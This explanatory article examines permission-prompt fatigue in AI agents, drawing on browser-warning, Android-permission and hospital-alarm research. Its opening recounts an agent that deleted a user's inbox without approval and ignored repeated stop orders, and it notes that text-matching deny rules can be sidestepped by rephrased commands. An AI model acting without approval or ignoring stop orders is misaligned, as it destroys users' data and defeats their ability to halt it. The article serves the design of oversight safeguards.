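# Permission-prompt fatigue and how often AI agents should interrupt users

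## What a permission prompt is and why people stop reading it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs commands, edits files, sends messages or spends money on a user's behalf. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so most agents can ask first. A permission prompt is a request for a person to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. It offers protection only if the person reads it. People who see many prompts tend to approve them by habit, which is called permission-prompt fatigue. Whoever builds or deploys an agent therefore has to decide how often it may interrupt.

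In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets a language model act on the user's computer. She had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox before pointing it at her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but it began deleting mail without her approval. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then ordered it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer, and a screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards that nothing worked until she killed every process on the machine. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the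 agent deleted the entire inbox, though one command visible in Yue's screenshot spared recent mail and anything on a "keep list".

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Tom's Hardware explained that this window holds everything the agent reads as well as the chat. When a large inbox fills the window, the software compresses the earlier contents and loses some of the information. Yue said the instruction to wait was lost this way. That plausibly explains how the deletions began, but it doesn't by itself explain why the agent kept going after three new orders to stop.

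### An instruction to ask and an enforced prompt

Yue had given an instruction, which is only more text for the model to take into account. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses her case to make the point that a sentence in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems for agents, has a category for designs with no known enforcement, which rely on "best-effort compliance from the agent."

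With an enforced prompt, a separate program intercepts each action the model proposes and blocks it until the conditions are met. OpenClaw had such a mechanism. Its *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's post, describes a "safety interlock" that runs a command only if the policy and a list of permitted commands allow it and, optionally, the user approves it. It is unclear whether Yue had turned on user approval. If a prompt of this kind had covered the deletion commands, compaction could not have removed it, because the rule is stored in the software's settings, not in the conversation.

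Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the same weakness as OpenClaw. In one of its modes, an automatic reviewer (a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person) applies limits that the user states in chat, such as "don't push". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that compaction can remove the message that states the limit, and advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

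### From a proposed command to an answer

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a web application. The model reads the relevant files, edits one, and then proposes checking the fix with the shell command `npm test`, which runs the project's test suite. So far the model has only produced text, and the surrounding program determines what happens to the proposed command.

That program first compares the command with the rules that the user or their organisation has set. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that command. Some read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt. `npm test` is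 not one of them, because it runs whatever code the project's test script contains.

If no rule matches and the session is in Manual mode, the agent pauses and a prompt appears. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and up to four answers. A plain yes runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" runs it and saves a rule allowing `npm test` followed by anything, which also applies in later sessions on the same project. Another yes switches the session to the automatic reviewer. A no blocks the command. If the user types a reason, the agent receives it and continues; otherwise, the agent stops.

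Two of the three ways to approve a request also reduce later prompts. A user who is tired of prompts can stop most of them with one keystroke, but this grants a much broader permission than the current request needs.

Permission rules can also miss commands they are meant to block, because they match the text of a command. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and recommends a sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat what the agent can touch and when it must ask as separate design questions. Prompt fatigue arises from how the second is answered.

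### Permission prompts, clarifying questions and plans

Agents also stop to ask clarifying questions about what the user wants, such as which database a new project should use. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, the model writes one to four of these questions at a time, each with two to four options, and the developer can let users type their own answer. These questions are harder to answer by reflex than permission prompts because no option simply means "carry on", although a hurried user can still pick the first one.

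To answer a permission prompt, the user must work out what the command would do and whether the task calls for it, often from a line of code they didn't write. Approving lets the agent carry on, and that is nearly always the right answer. The toolkit also lets developers offer choices beyond yes and no, so a user can approve the action with changes, or refuse it and suggest another way.

Plan approval comes earlier and covers more of the work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and the program ordinarily blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor or ask the agent to revise it. A user who accepts the plan can choose to review each edit or leave the edits to the automatic reviewer. One decision can then replace dozens, but the user makes it before the details exist. Yue had in effect asked for plan approval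 by requesting a list of suggestions followed by a pause.

All of these are interruptions because the agent cannot continue until someone answers. They tire people in different ways, and permission prompts are the ones people are most likely to approve without thinking.

### Why attention fades

Writers on agents tend to call the whole problem "fatigue". Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts risk "privacy fatigue", which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. Yan suggests that repeated decisions could lead to "approval fatigue" over longer use. The word covers at least three causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

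Habituation means paying less attention to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. A permission prompt appears in the same place each time, the same key dismisses it, and nothing bad follows. Eventually the user presses the key before reading the command, even if they aren't tired and haven't decided to ignore the prompt. Because habituation depends on sameness, designers can try to counter it by making the prompt rare, changing how it looks, or requiring an unusual response when the action is dangerous. A new look also becomes familiar, so a redesign may help only for a while.

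Reviewers tire because judging prompts takes effort. They have to read each shell command and imagine its effects, and they will put less effort into the fortieth prompt of an afternoon than the first, even if no two prompts look alike. Varying the design doesn't help a tired reviewer and may make matters worse, since every unfamiliar layout takes more reading. Fewer or easier decisions help, as does a break or a second person to share the work.

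The remaining cause is a reasonable decision by the user, who may notice that nearly every request is harmless and conclude that careful reading is a poor use of time. Three terms help show how reasonable this is. The base rate is the share of prompts that concern a harmful action, meaning one the user would refuse if they understood it. A false alarm is a prompt about a harmless action. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses when asked to approve them. In an invented case of 1,000 prompts, two of them harmful, we can compare a user who judges every prompt correctly with one who approves everything.

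| Action behind the prompt | Prompts | Refusals by the perfect judge | Refusals by the user who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmless (false alarm) | 998 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2 | 0 |

At a base rate of 0.2%, one prompt in 500 is for a harmful action and the other 499 are false alarms. A user who sees 20 prompts a day would get a harmful one about once every 25 working days. A user who catches every harmful action and approves everything else approves 99.8% of prompts, while one who catches none approves 100%. These rates are so close that a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading.

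Now add the cost of reading. Let *p* be the base rate, *k* the chance that careful reading reveals a harmful action, *L* the loss if the action goes through, and *c* the cost of reading one prompt. Reading pays, on average, when

*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*.

If careful reading takes 20 seconds and catches four in five harmful actions, and 0.2% of actions are harmful, then reading is worth the time only when a harmful action would take more than 20 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8) = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, of the user's time. A bad edit that takes ten minutes to reverse is far below that threshold, but deleting a working inbox may well exceed it.

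Giving users a rest or redesigning the prompts doesn't change this calculation, unless the redesign makes prompts quicker to read or harm easier to spot. Otherwise, the remedy is to raise *p*, the probability that a prompt concerns a harmful action. An agent can do this by taking plainly harmless actions without asking, so that the remaining prompts are worth reading.

Users can also misjudge whether a prompt is worth reading, because unnoticed harm makes harmful actions seem rarer than they are. If an employer or customer bears part of the loss, skipping the prompt can be reasonable for the user but bad for others. People also tend to skim prompts and slow down only for commands that look alarming, so they can miss a harmful action that looks routine. Some false alarms are still useful. Yan points out that someone who asked an agent to book an airport ride may still want to be asked before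 it spends the money.

All three causes look the same from outside because each leads users to approve quickly, but they differ in what changes the catch rate. If a new design alone restores it, habituation was probably a cause. If it falls through the day whatever the prompts look like, tiredness is the better guess. If neither design nor rest makes a difference but a higher share of harmful requests does, users were approving requests because most were harmless. In practice the causes will often be mixed, and a user who began by judging the odds can end up not seeing the prompt at all.

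### Too few prompts or too many

An agent that seldom asks for permission will take some harmful actions that nobody has seen, while one that asks about everything will show them all to a user who may have stopped reading. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found products at both extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that users split in a similar way. She said most either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why they have more work.

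The number of harmful actions that permission prompts stop equals the number the agent attempts, times the share that reaches the user, times the share of those that the user catches. Showing more prompts raises the share that reaches the user but tends to lower the share the user catches.

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, two of them harmful, a user who is asked about every action and catches 20% of the harmful ones would stop 0.4 harmful actions on average. If the software instead ran 900 actions without asking, including one of the harmful ones, and the user caught 80% of harmful actions among the remaining 100, the average would rise to 0.8. A tenth of the prompts would stop twice as much harm, even though the user never had a chance to stop one of the harmful actions. But if having fewer prompts raised the catch rate only to 30%, the average would be 0.3, which is worse than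 asking about every action.

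## How people respond to repeated browser warnings and phone permission requests

How often an agent should ask for permission depends partly on how quickly people stop reading frequent requests. Browsers and phones have asked people to make similar decisions for much longer than agents have, and researchers have measured how people respond, in one case to over 25 million warnings.

### Browser warnings

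When a browser suspects that a page is dangerous, it can show a full-page warning in place of the page, and the user can turn back or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted 25,405,944 of these warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. The warnings appeared during normal browsing to users who had agreed to share usage statistics with the browser's maker.

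Some warnings were about malware (harmful software) or phishing (fake pages that trick people into giving up passwords). Others were about a site's security certificate, which the browser uses to check that it has reached the real site. The table shows the click-through rates, the share of warnings that users bypassed.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
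| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from the same Google list of dangerous sites, which had very few false alarms, so clicking through was nearly always a mistake. Users avoided it at least three-quarters of the time. Certificate warnings are less reliable. They can appear because an attacker is intercepting the connection or because a site owner let a certificate expire, and the browser usually can't tell which. Some of the people who clicked through certificate warnings were therefore probably right to do so.

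Chrome users bypassed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and false alarms don't explain the difference. Bypassing the warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and were still bypassed more often. Firefox's certificate warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users had no chance to heed a warning there. That could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. Differences between the two browsers' users probably explain only a few points.

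The remaining explanation is that Firefox remembered a user's exceptions and Chrome didn't. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits another nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and bypass one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome they see ten and bypass nine, a rate of 90%, although they behaved the same way. Akhawe and Felt didn't measure how often people return to such sites, so nobody knows how much of the gap this explains. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that offers "don't ask again". Each saved rule removes prompts that the user would have approved, so the approval rate can fall even if the user reads no more carefully.

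Akhawe and Felt rejected security researchers' long-running joke that users would always choose dancing pigs over security, partly because most bypass rates were low. They also had evidence that at least some users read the warnings. Chrome's certificate warning described the specific fault, and users bypassed 81.8% of the warnings about an unrecognised issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, a fifth of the people who reached the final confirmation box unticked the option to remember the exception.

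Chrome users also showed signs of fatigue. The most common warnings were about an unrecognised certificate issuer, and users dismissed these fastest. About half the click-throughs took less than 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. This is consistent with habituation, but people may also have had better reasons to dismiss the common warning, for instance because a site they trusted always produced it.

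Akhawe and Felt cite two earlier laboratory studies in which 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning much like the one that people bypassed 33% of the time in ordinary use. In one of the studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The 33% figure also has a weakness, since it is based on only 10,976 warnings, all from pre-release versions of Firefox. Still, a test with nothing real at stake can make people look more careless than they are.

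### Consent dialogs

A consent dialog is more like an agent's permission prompt than a browser warning is, because it asks the user to agree rather than advising them to stop. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the user's freedom to choose both reduced agreement, although findings in social psychology had suggested that a polite request would increase it.

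Their explanation is that software installers have trained people to accept. An installer typically won't continue until the user accepts a long licence agreement, so people learn to press the button. In the experiment, the more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. If this explanation is right, the habit carries over between programs, and users may bring it to the first prompt from an agent they have never used. However, neither answer in the experiment was wrong, so although it shows what makes people agree, it doesn't measure how often they agree to something harmful.

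Cookie banners, which ask whether a website may track its visitors, are a more recent example. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them towards it. Of the manipulative designs, hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect. In *Designing Consent* (2026), the same researchers again report a strong effect from extra clicks.

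Extra clicks made little difference in the browser data, perhaps because those users wanted something different. Someone determined to reach a page will click three times to get there, while someone who only wants a banner gone will take whichever answer is closest. Most people answering an agent's prompt want to get back to work, so they are likely to approve if refusing takes more effort. In Claude Code, a user who refuses has to type a reason if they want the agent to carry on.

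### Phone permissions

Early versions of Android listed everything an app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages, on the last screen before installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in person to find out whether they read the list.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. People can exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones, then asked what the previous screen had shown. Of the 24 people in this analysis, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the permission list was there, and ten didn't know it existed.

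Three of the participants who knew about the permission list said they had stopped reading it. Another had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did. About 90% of apps requested at least one permission, so the permission screen appeared almost every time and did little to show users which apps deserved a closer look.

Reading the permission list didn't guarantee understanding it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, drawn at random from a set of eleven, about what different permissions allow. Only eight of 302 respondents got all three right. Across all answers, 21% were fully correct, meaning they included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% included at least one correct option. The design caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money",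 and almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls. People who said they had looked at permissions scored 30%, against 19% for the rest.

The screen did help some people, since a fifth of the participants observed in person could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that these careful users might protect others by complaining in app reviews, which 88% of participants read. An agent's prompts lack this protection because usually only one person reads each proposed command.

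Android has since moved many sensitive requests to run time. A camera request, for example, now appears when an app first tries to use the camera, and the user can refuse it and still use the app. The timing helps users judge why the app needs access. A camera request makes sense just after the user taps a button to scan a document, but looks odd in a calculator. However, users now see several requests during use instead of one screen before installation. We can't tell from the 2012 figures whether people read these requests more carefully, because those participants saw a single list and had to accept everything on it or not install the app.

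### How fast attention falls and how far it recovers

Felt's participants had already been using their phones for some time, so the study couldn't show how their attention had changed. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people from their first exposure to the warnings, in a laboratory experiment and then in ordinary life.

In the laboratory, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, and rated how serious each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed with each showing, for example by turning red or jiggling. The researchers mixed in new images of ordinary software every day so they could separate habituation from general tiredness.

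Attention fell within each day and across the week. The average number of points where a person's eyes rested fell by about a fifth, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. In an earlier brain-scanning experiment, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that visual processing dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning, with smaller declines afterwards.

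A night without warnings restored some attention. On average, people's eyes rested on 0.37 more points when a warning first appeared each day than when it last appeared the day before, but attention still declined over the week. The brain scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days and none on the fifth. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the loss of attention but didn't improve overnight recovery.

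Paying less attention isn't necessarily dangerous, because someone who recognises a warning may refuse without rereading it. So Vance and colleagues also measured decisions. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three of its apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had passed a quiz on these permissions. They believed the store had no connection to the researchers, who had warned them that such apps could be harmful.

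This was in effect a seeded test, since the researchers knew which requests the students should refuse. The 102 students in the analysis saw 7,248 permission screens, of which 2,695 included a forbidden permission. Over three weeks, the share of forbidden permissions that students caught fell from 87% to 55% among those whose screens always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose screens changed in appearance.

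The students saw fewer than five screens a day. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen reduced the odds of refusing a forbidden permission by about 2.7% for the group whose screens never changed. The average student saw 71 screens, enough to lower the odds of refusing from the model's starting estimate of about 8 to 1 (89%) to about 1.2 to 1 (54%), which is close to the observed result. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing, though this estimate is imprecise.

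Students may have become habituated to the warnings, or they may have decided that the warnings were empty because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But nothing bad happened in either group, and both started at 87%, so the 21-point gap that opened between them probably arose because one group's screens never changed. The group with changing screens still dropped 11 points, which could reflect disbelief, boredom with the task, or habituation to the changes themselves.

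### The case for ignoring warnings

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people are often right to ignore security advice. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, while an attack harms only a few people each year. The advice is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents, averaged over all users, outweighs the effort of following it.

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, the average loss is a tenth of an hour per user per year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that every day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

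Herley applied the same test to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average user lost 2.22 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. In the United States, banks also refunded most of the stolen money, so users had even less reason to check.

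Herley wrote that, to a good approximation, all certificate warnings were false alarms, and he could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. This part of his argument is weaker than it looks because, as he noted, attackers usually avoid certificates altogether so that they don't set off a warning. The warnings may therefore prevent attacks that never show up in the data, and if everyone started to ignore them, attackers would have less reason to avoid setting them off. He accepted that certificates were still necessary and that much security advice has some benefit.

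Herley showed that ignoring advice can be rational. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) tested whether users' security choices are rational in practice. In the study, 150 online workers played a game with a simulated bank account that held up to $5 of real money. Players were told their chance of losing it to a simulated hacker (1%, 20% or 50%) and could reduce that risk by entering a code from their phone at each login. The researchers compared the money the codes would save, on average, with the value of the time spent entering them.

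More than half of the players made the choice that paid best. Those facing the highest risk were far more likely to choose well than those facing the lowest, and in the medium-risk games the share who chose well rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second. Players also tended to repeat their first decision. So people respond to costs and risks, but not reliably enough to assume that the prompts they ignore aren't worth reading. Agent users usually face low risks, where players chose worst, and nobody tells them the odds. The game asked for one decision at the start of each round, so it provides little evidence about how someone answers their fortieth prompt of the day.

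Redmiles and colleagues agreed with Herley that urging every user to take every precaution can cost more than it saves. They recommended aiming advice at people who face higher risks or lower costs.

The earlier calculation of when a permission prompt is worth reading follows Herley's logic. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 20 prompts a day spends about seven hours on them over 250 working days, so reading them is justified only if it prevents more than seven hours' worth of damage a year.

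### From warnings to agent prompts

Agent users can see far more requests than the people in these studies did. The students in the app-store experiment saw 71 screens in three weeks, while a developer who approves an agent's commands one at a time could see that many in a day. If habituation depends mainly on the number of exposures, the decline seen in the students could happen much faster in agent users. But Vance and colleagues caution that people may habituate differently when the same number of warnings arrives in a shorter time.

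Agent prompts also vary more, since each one can contain a different command, but a user who has learned to recognise the box may not notice that the command inside it is new. In the app-store experiment, the listed permissions changed from app to app, yet the catch rate still fell to 55% among students whose screens always looked the same. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

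The shell commands that AI agents ask to run are harder to understand than phone permissions. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, each with a fixed label in ordinary words, and people still misunderstood most of those they saw. A shell command can do almost anything, and may run a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. Many agent users are programmers who can read such commands, but people with technical skills aren't always cautious. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users bypassed 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

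Agent users have one advantage because they set the task and can check whether a command fits it. This context may help. When Felt and colleagues asked people to explain the permissions of an app they already used, 24% showed a reasonable understanding, while only 3% of survey respondents answered all three quiz questions correctly. The two tests were too different to compare directly.

The low click-through rates for malware and phishing warnings are the least likely to apply to AI agents' permission prompts. Those warnings appear only when the browser has good evidence of danger, and they advise the user to leave. A user who turns back usually misses only one page. An agent's permission prompt typically appears because an action belongs to a certain category, whether or not anything looks wrong, and refusing it holds up work that the user asked for. Certificate warnings and Android's old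 installation screen are closer comparisons, and people bypassed or overlooked both much more often.

Even the app-store experiment probably overstates how carefully agent users read prompts. More than a third of its screens contained a permission that the students had been told to refuse, so they had good reason to keep reading. Agent users have far less reason to if only one prompt in 500 is harmful, as in the earlier example.

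## How hospital staff respond to frequent alarms

In the app-store experiment, students should have refused more than a third of the screens they saw. Critical alarms are a much smaller share of what hospital nurses hear, closer to the share of permission prompts that an agent's user should refuse. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, only 50 of 11,745 bedside alarms were critical, about one in 235, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Hospitals also have records of how staff respond to alarms and, less completely, of the harm that results when they don't respond.

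Definitions of alarm fatigue vary. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, most of which described it as a gradual loss of responsiveness in staff who hear too many alarms, or too many that need no action. Some of the alarms that need no action are false, for example because a sensor has slipped, and others correctly report a change that needs no treatment. Both interrupt the nurse needlessly, much as a permission prompt for a harmless command interrupts a user.

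### Alarms from bedside monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

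Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked, because the heart signal was weak in six of the monitor's seven recording channels and the software made poor use of the seventh. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 168 times. Guidelines recommend treating episodes that last 30 seconds or more. Only 12 lasted that long, and all of them were life-threatening.

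Poor settings added to the number of alarms. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the default alarm limit was 130. The monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for six days, although a nurse could have prevented many of them by raising the limit.

### How quickly nurses respond

In the Philadelphia study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but HealthDay reported that nurses answered the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. They put off answering many alarms, but they could usually tell which ones mattered.

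Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses responded faster early in a shift, which suggests that tiredness plays a part. They were also faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed action, which looks more like a sensible judgement that another alarm was likely to need action too. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than others, perhaps because they had not yet got used to the alarms or were less able to tell which ones could wait.

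*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. Busy hours mainly slowed responses to the milder alarms. The study estimated that 48 extra alarms an hour would add about ten seconds to the median for mild alarms and less than half a second for severe ones. It couldn't show which alarms were true, so it doesn't show whether the slower responses did any harm.

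The Swedish monitors made a different sound for each level of severity, and a nurse who knows the patient can often guess the cause of an alarm. An agent's permission prompt may give no such cue, so the user has to read it to judge how important it is.

Even with these cues, staff sometimes miss an emergency. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a man in intensive care whose heart rate rose and blood oxygen fell, setting off alarms. Staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. He suffered irreversible brain damage and died several days later.

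The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Other factors included alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36 cases), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), and alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere they needed to (25). Most hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the figures can't be used to calculate how often they happen.

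### Alerts on doctors' screens

Hospital software also interrupts doctors, such as when they prescribe two drugs that interact or open the record of a patient who is due for a vaccination. Doctors can override these alerts, and usually do. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96% and tests two explanations for them. If alerts overload people, those who get more alerts, or a larger number of useless ones, should accept a smaller share. If people habituate, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often later.

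The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

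This supports the overload explanation, but the study compared clinicians with one another and didn't test what happens when a hospital removes reminders. Repeats can also lower the acceptance rate without any loss of attention, because a doctor with a good reason to override a reminder will probably do so again at the next visit. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time.

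Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation. Of the six new reminders they followed, only the one for flu vaccination showed acceptance peaking early and then falling, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, the health centres had used the same software since 2003, so clinicians may have habituated to the look of its reminders long before these six were added. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

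Clinicians have continued to accept other alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes may affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these warnings in both 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the warnings about patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only about 4% of the rest. Since the warnings came from the same system, habituation is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Clinicians may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could take it again.

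An override isn't always a mistake. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was a plan to measure the blood pressure again, followed by plans to review the chart or talk to the patient. Override rates, like approval rates for permission prompts, don't show how often people chose correctly.

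### Attempts to reduce alarms

Hospitals can widen the limits that set off an alarm, or fit them to each patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine recent studies of alarm management. In one, a children's unit changed its limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% and had up to 43% fewer alarms that needed no action, with no reported loss of safety. In another, the total number of alarms rose after staff fitted the limits to each patient.

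Silencing one type of alarm may do little to reduce the total. After a study by Drew and colleagues, their hospital silenced alarms for a heart rhythm that doesn't need treatment according to guidelines. In the month studied, none of the 4,361 alarms for this rhythm accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and 95% were false. The hospital expected the change to prevent more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

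A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many alarms, because many stop by themselves. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an estimate that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%. That estimate came from replaying old recordings, so it doesn't measure the effect on patients. The right delay depends on the condition. Waiting ten seconds before reporting ventricular tachycardia would have removed 85% of the true alarms in San Francisco, while waiting 30 seconds would have held back the alarm in all 12 life-threatening episodes.

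Another approach is to make alerts harder to dismiss as the danger increases. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software checks each prescription and assigns any problem to one of three levels.

| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged in 2024 | Share stopped |
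|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The alert levels covered different problems, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the hospital turned a reminder into a warning. The figure for mandatory alerts mostly reflects the software's refusal to issue the prescription. Still, notices that required no response from the doctor stopped almost no prescriptions.

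In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists corrected the dosage rule for a nasal spray used by children. Alerts about the spray rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors dropped or changed 85% of the prescriptions that triggered them. Doctors dropped or changed 22% of all flagged prescriptions in March and 40% in May, even though they saw about a quarter more alerts in May. If they heeded 85% of the spray alerts that month, they heeded about 24% of the others, roughly the same as before. The extra alerts were useful and apparently didn't make doctors ignore the rest.

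Removing useless alerts has modestly changed how staff treat the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before it removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Training has also helped a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that intensive care nurses investigated and dealt with rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. They still silenced, ignored or were late to answer more than half.

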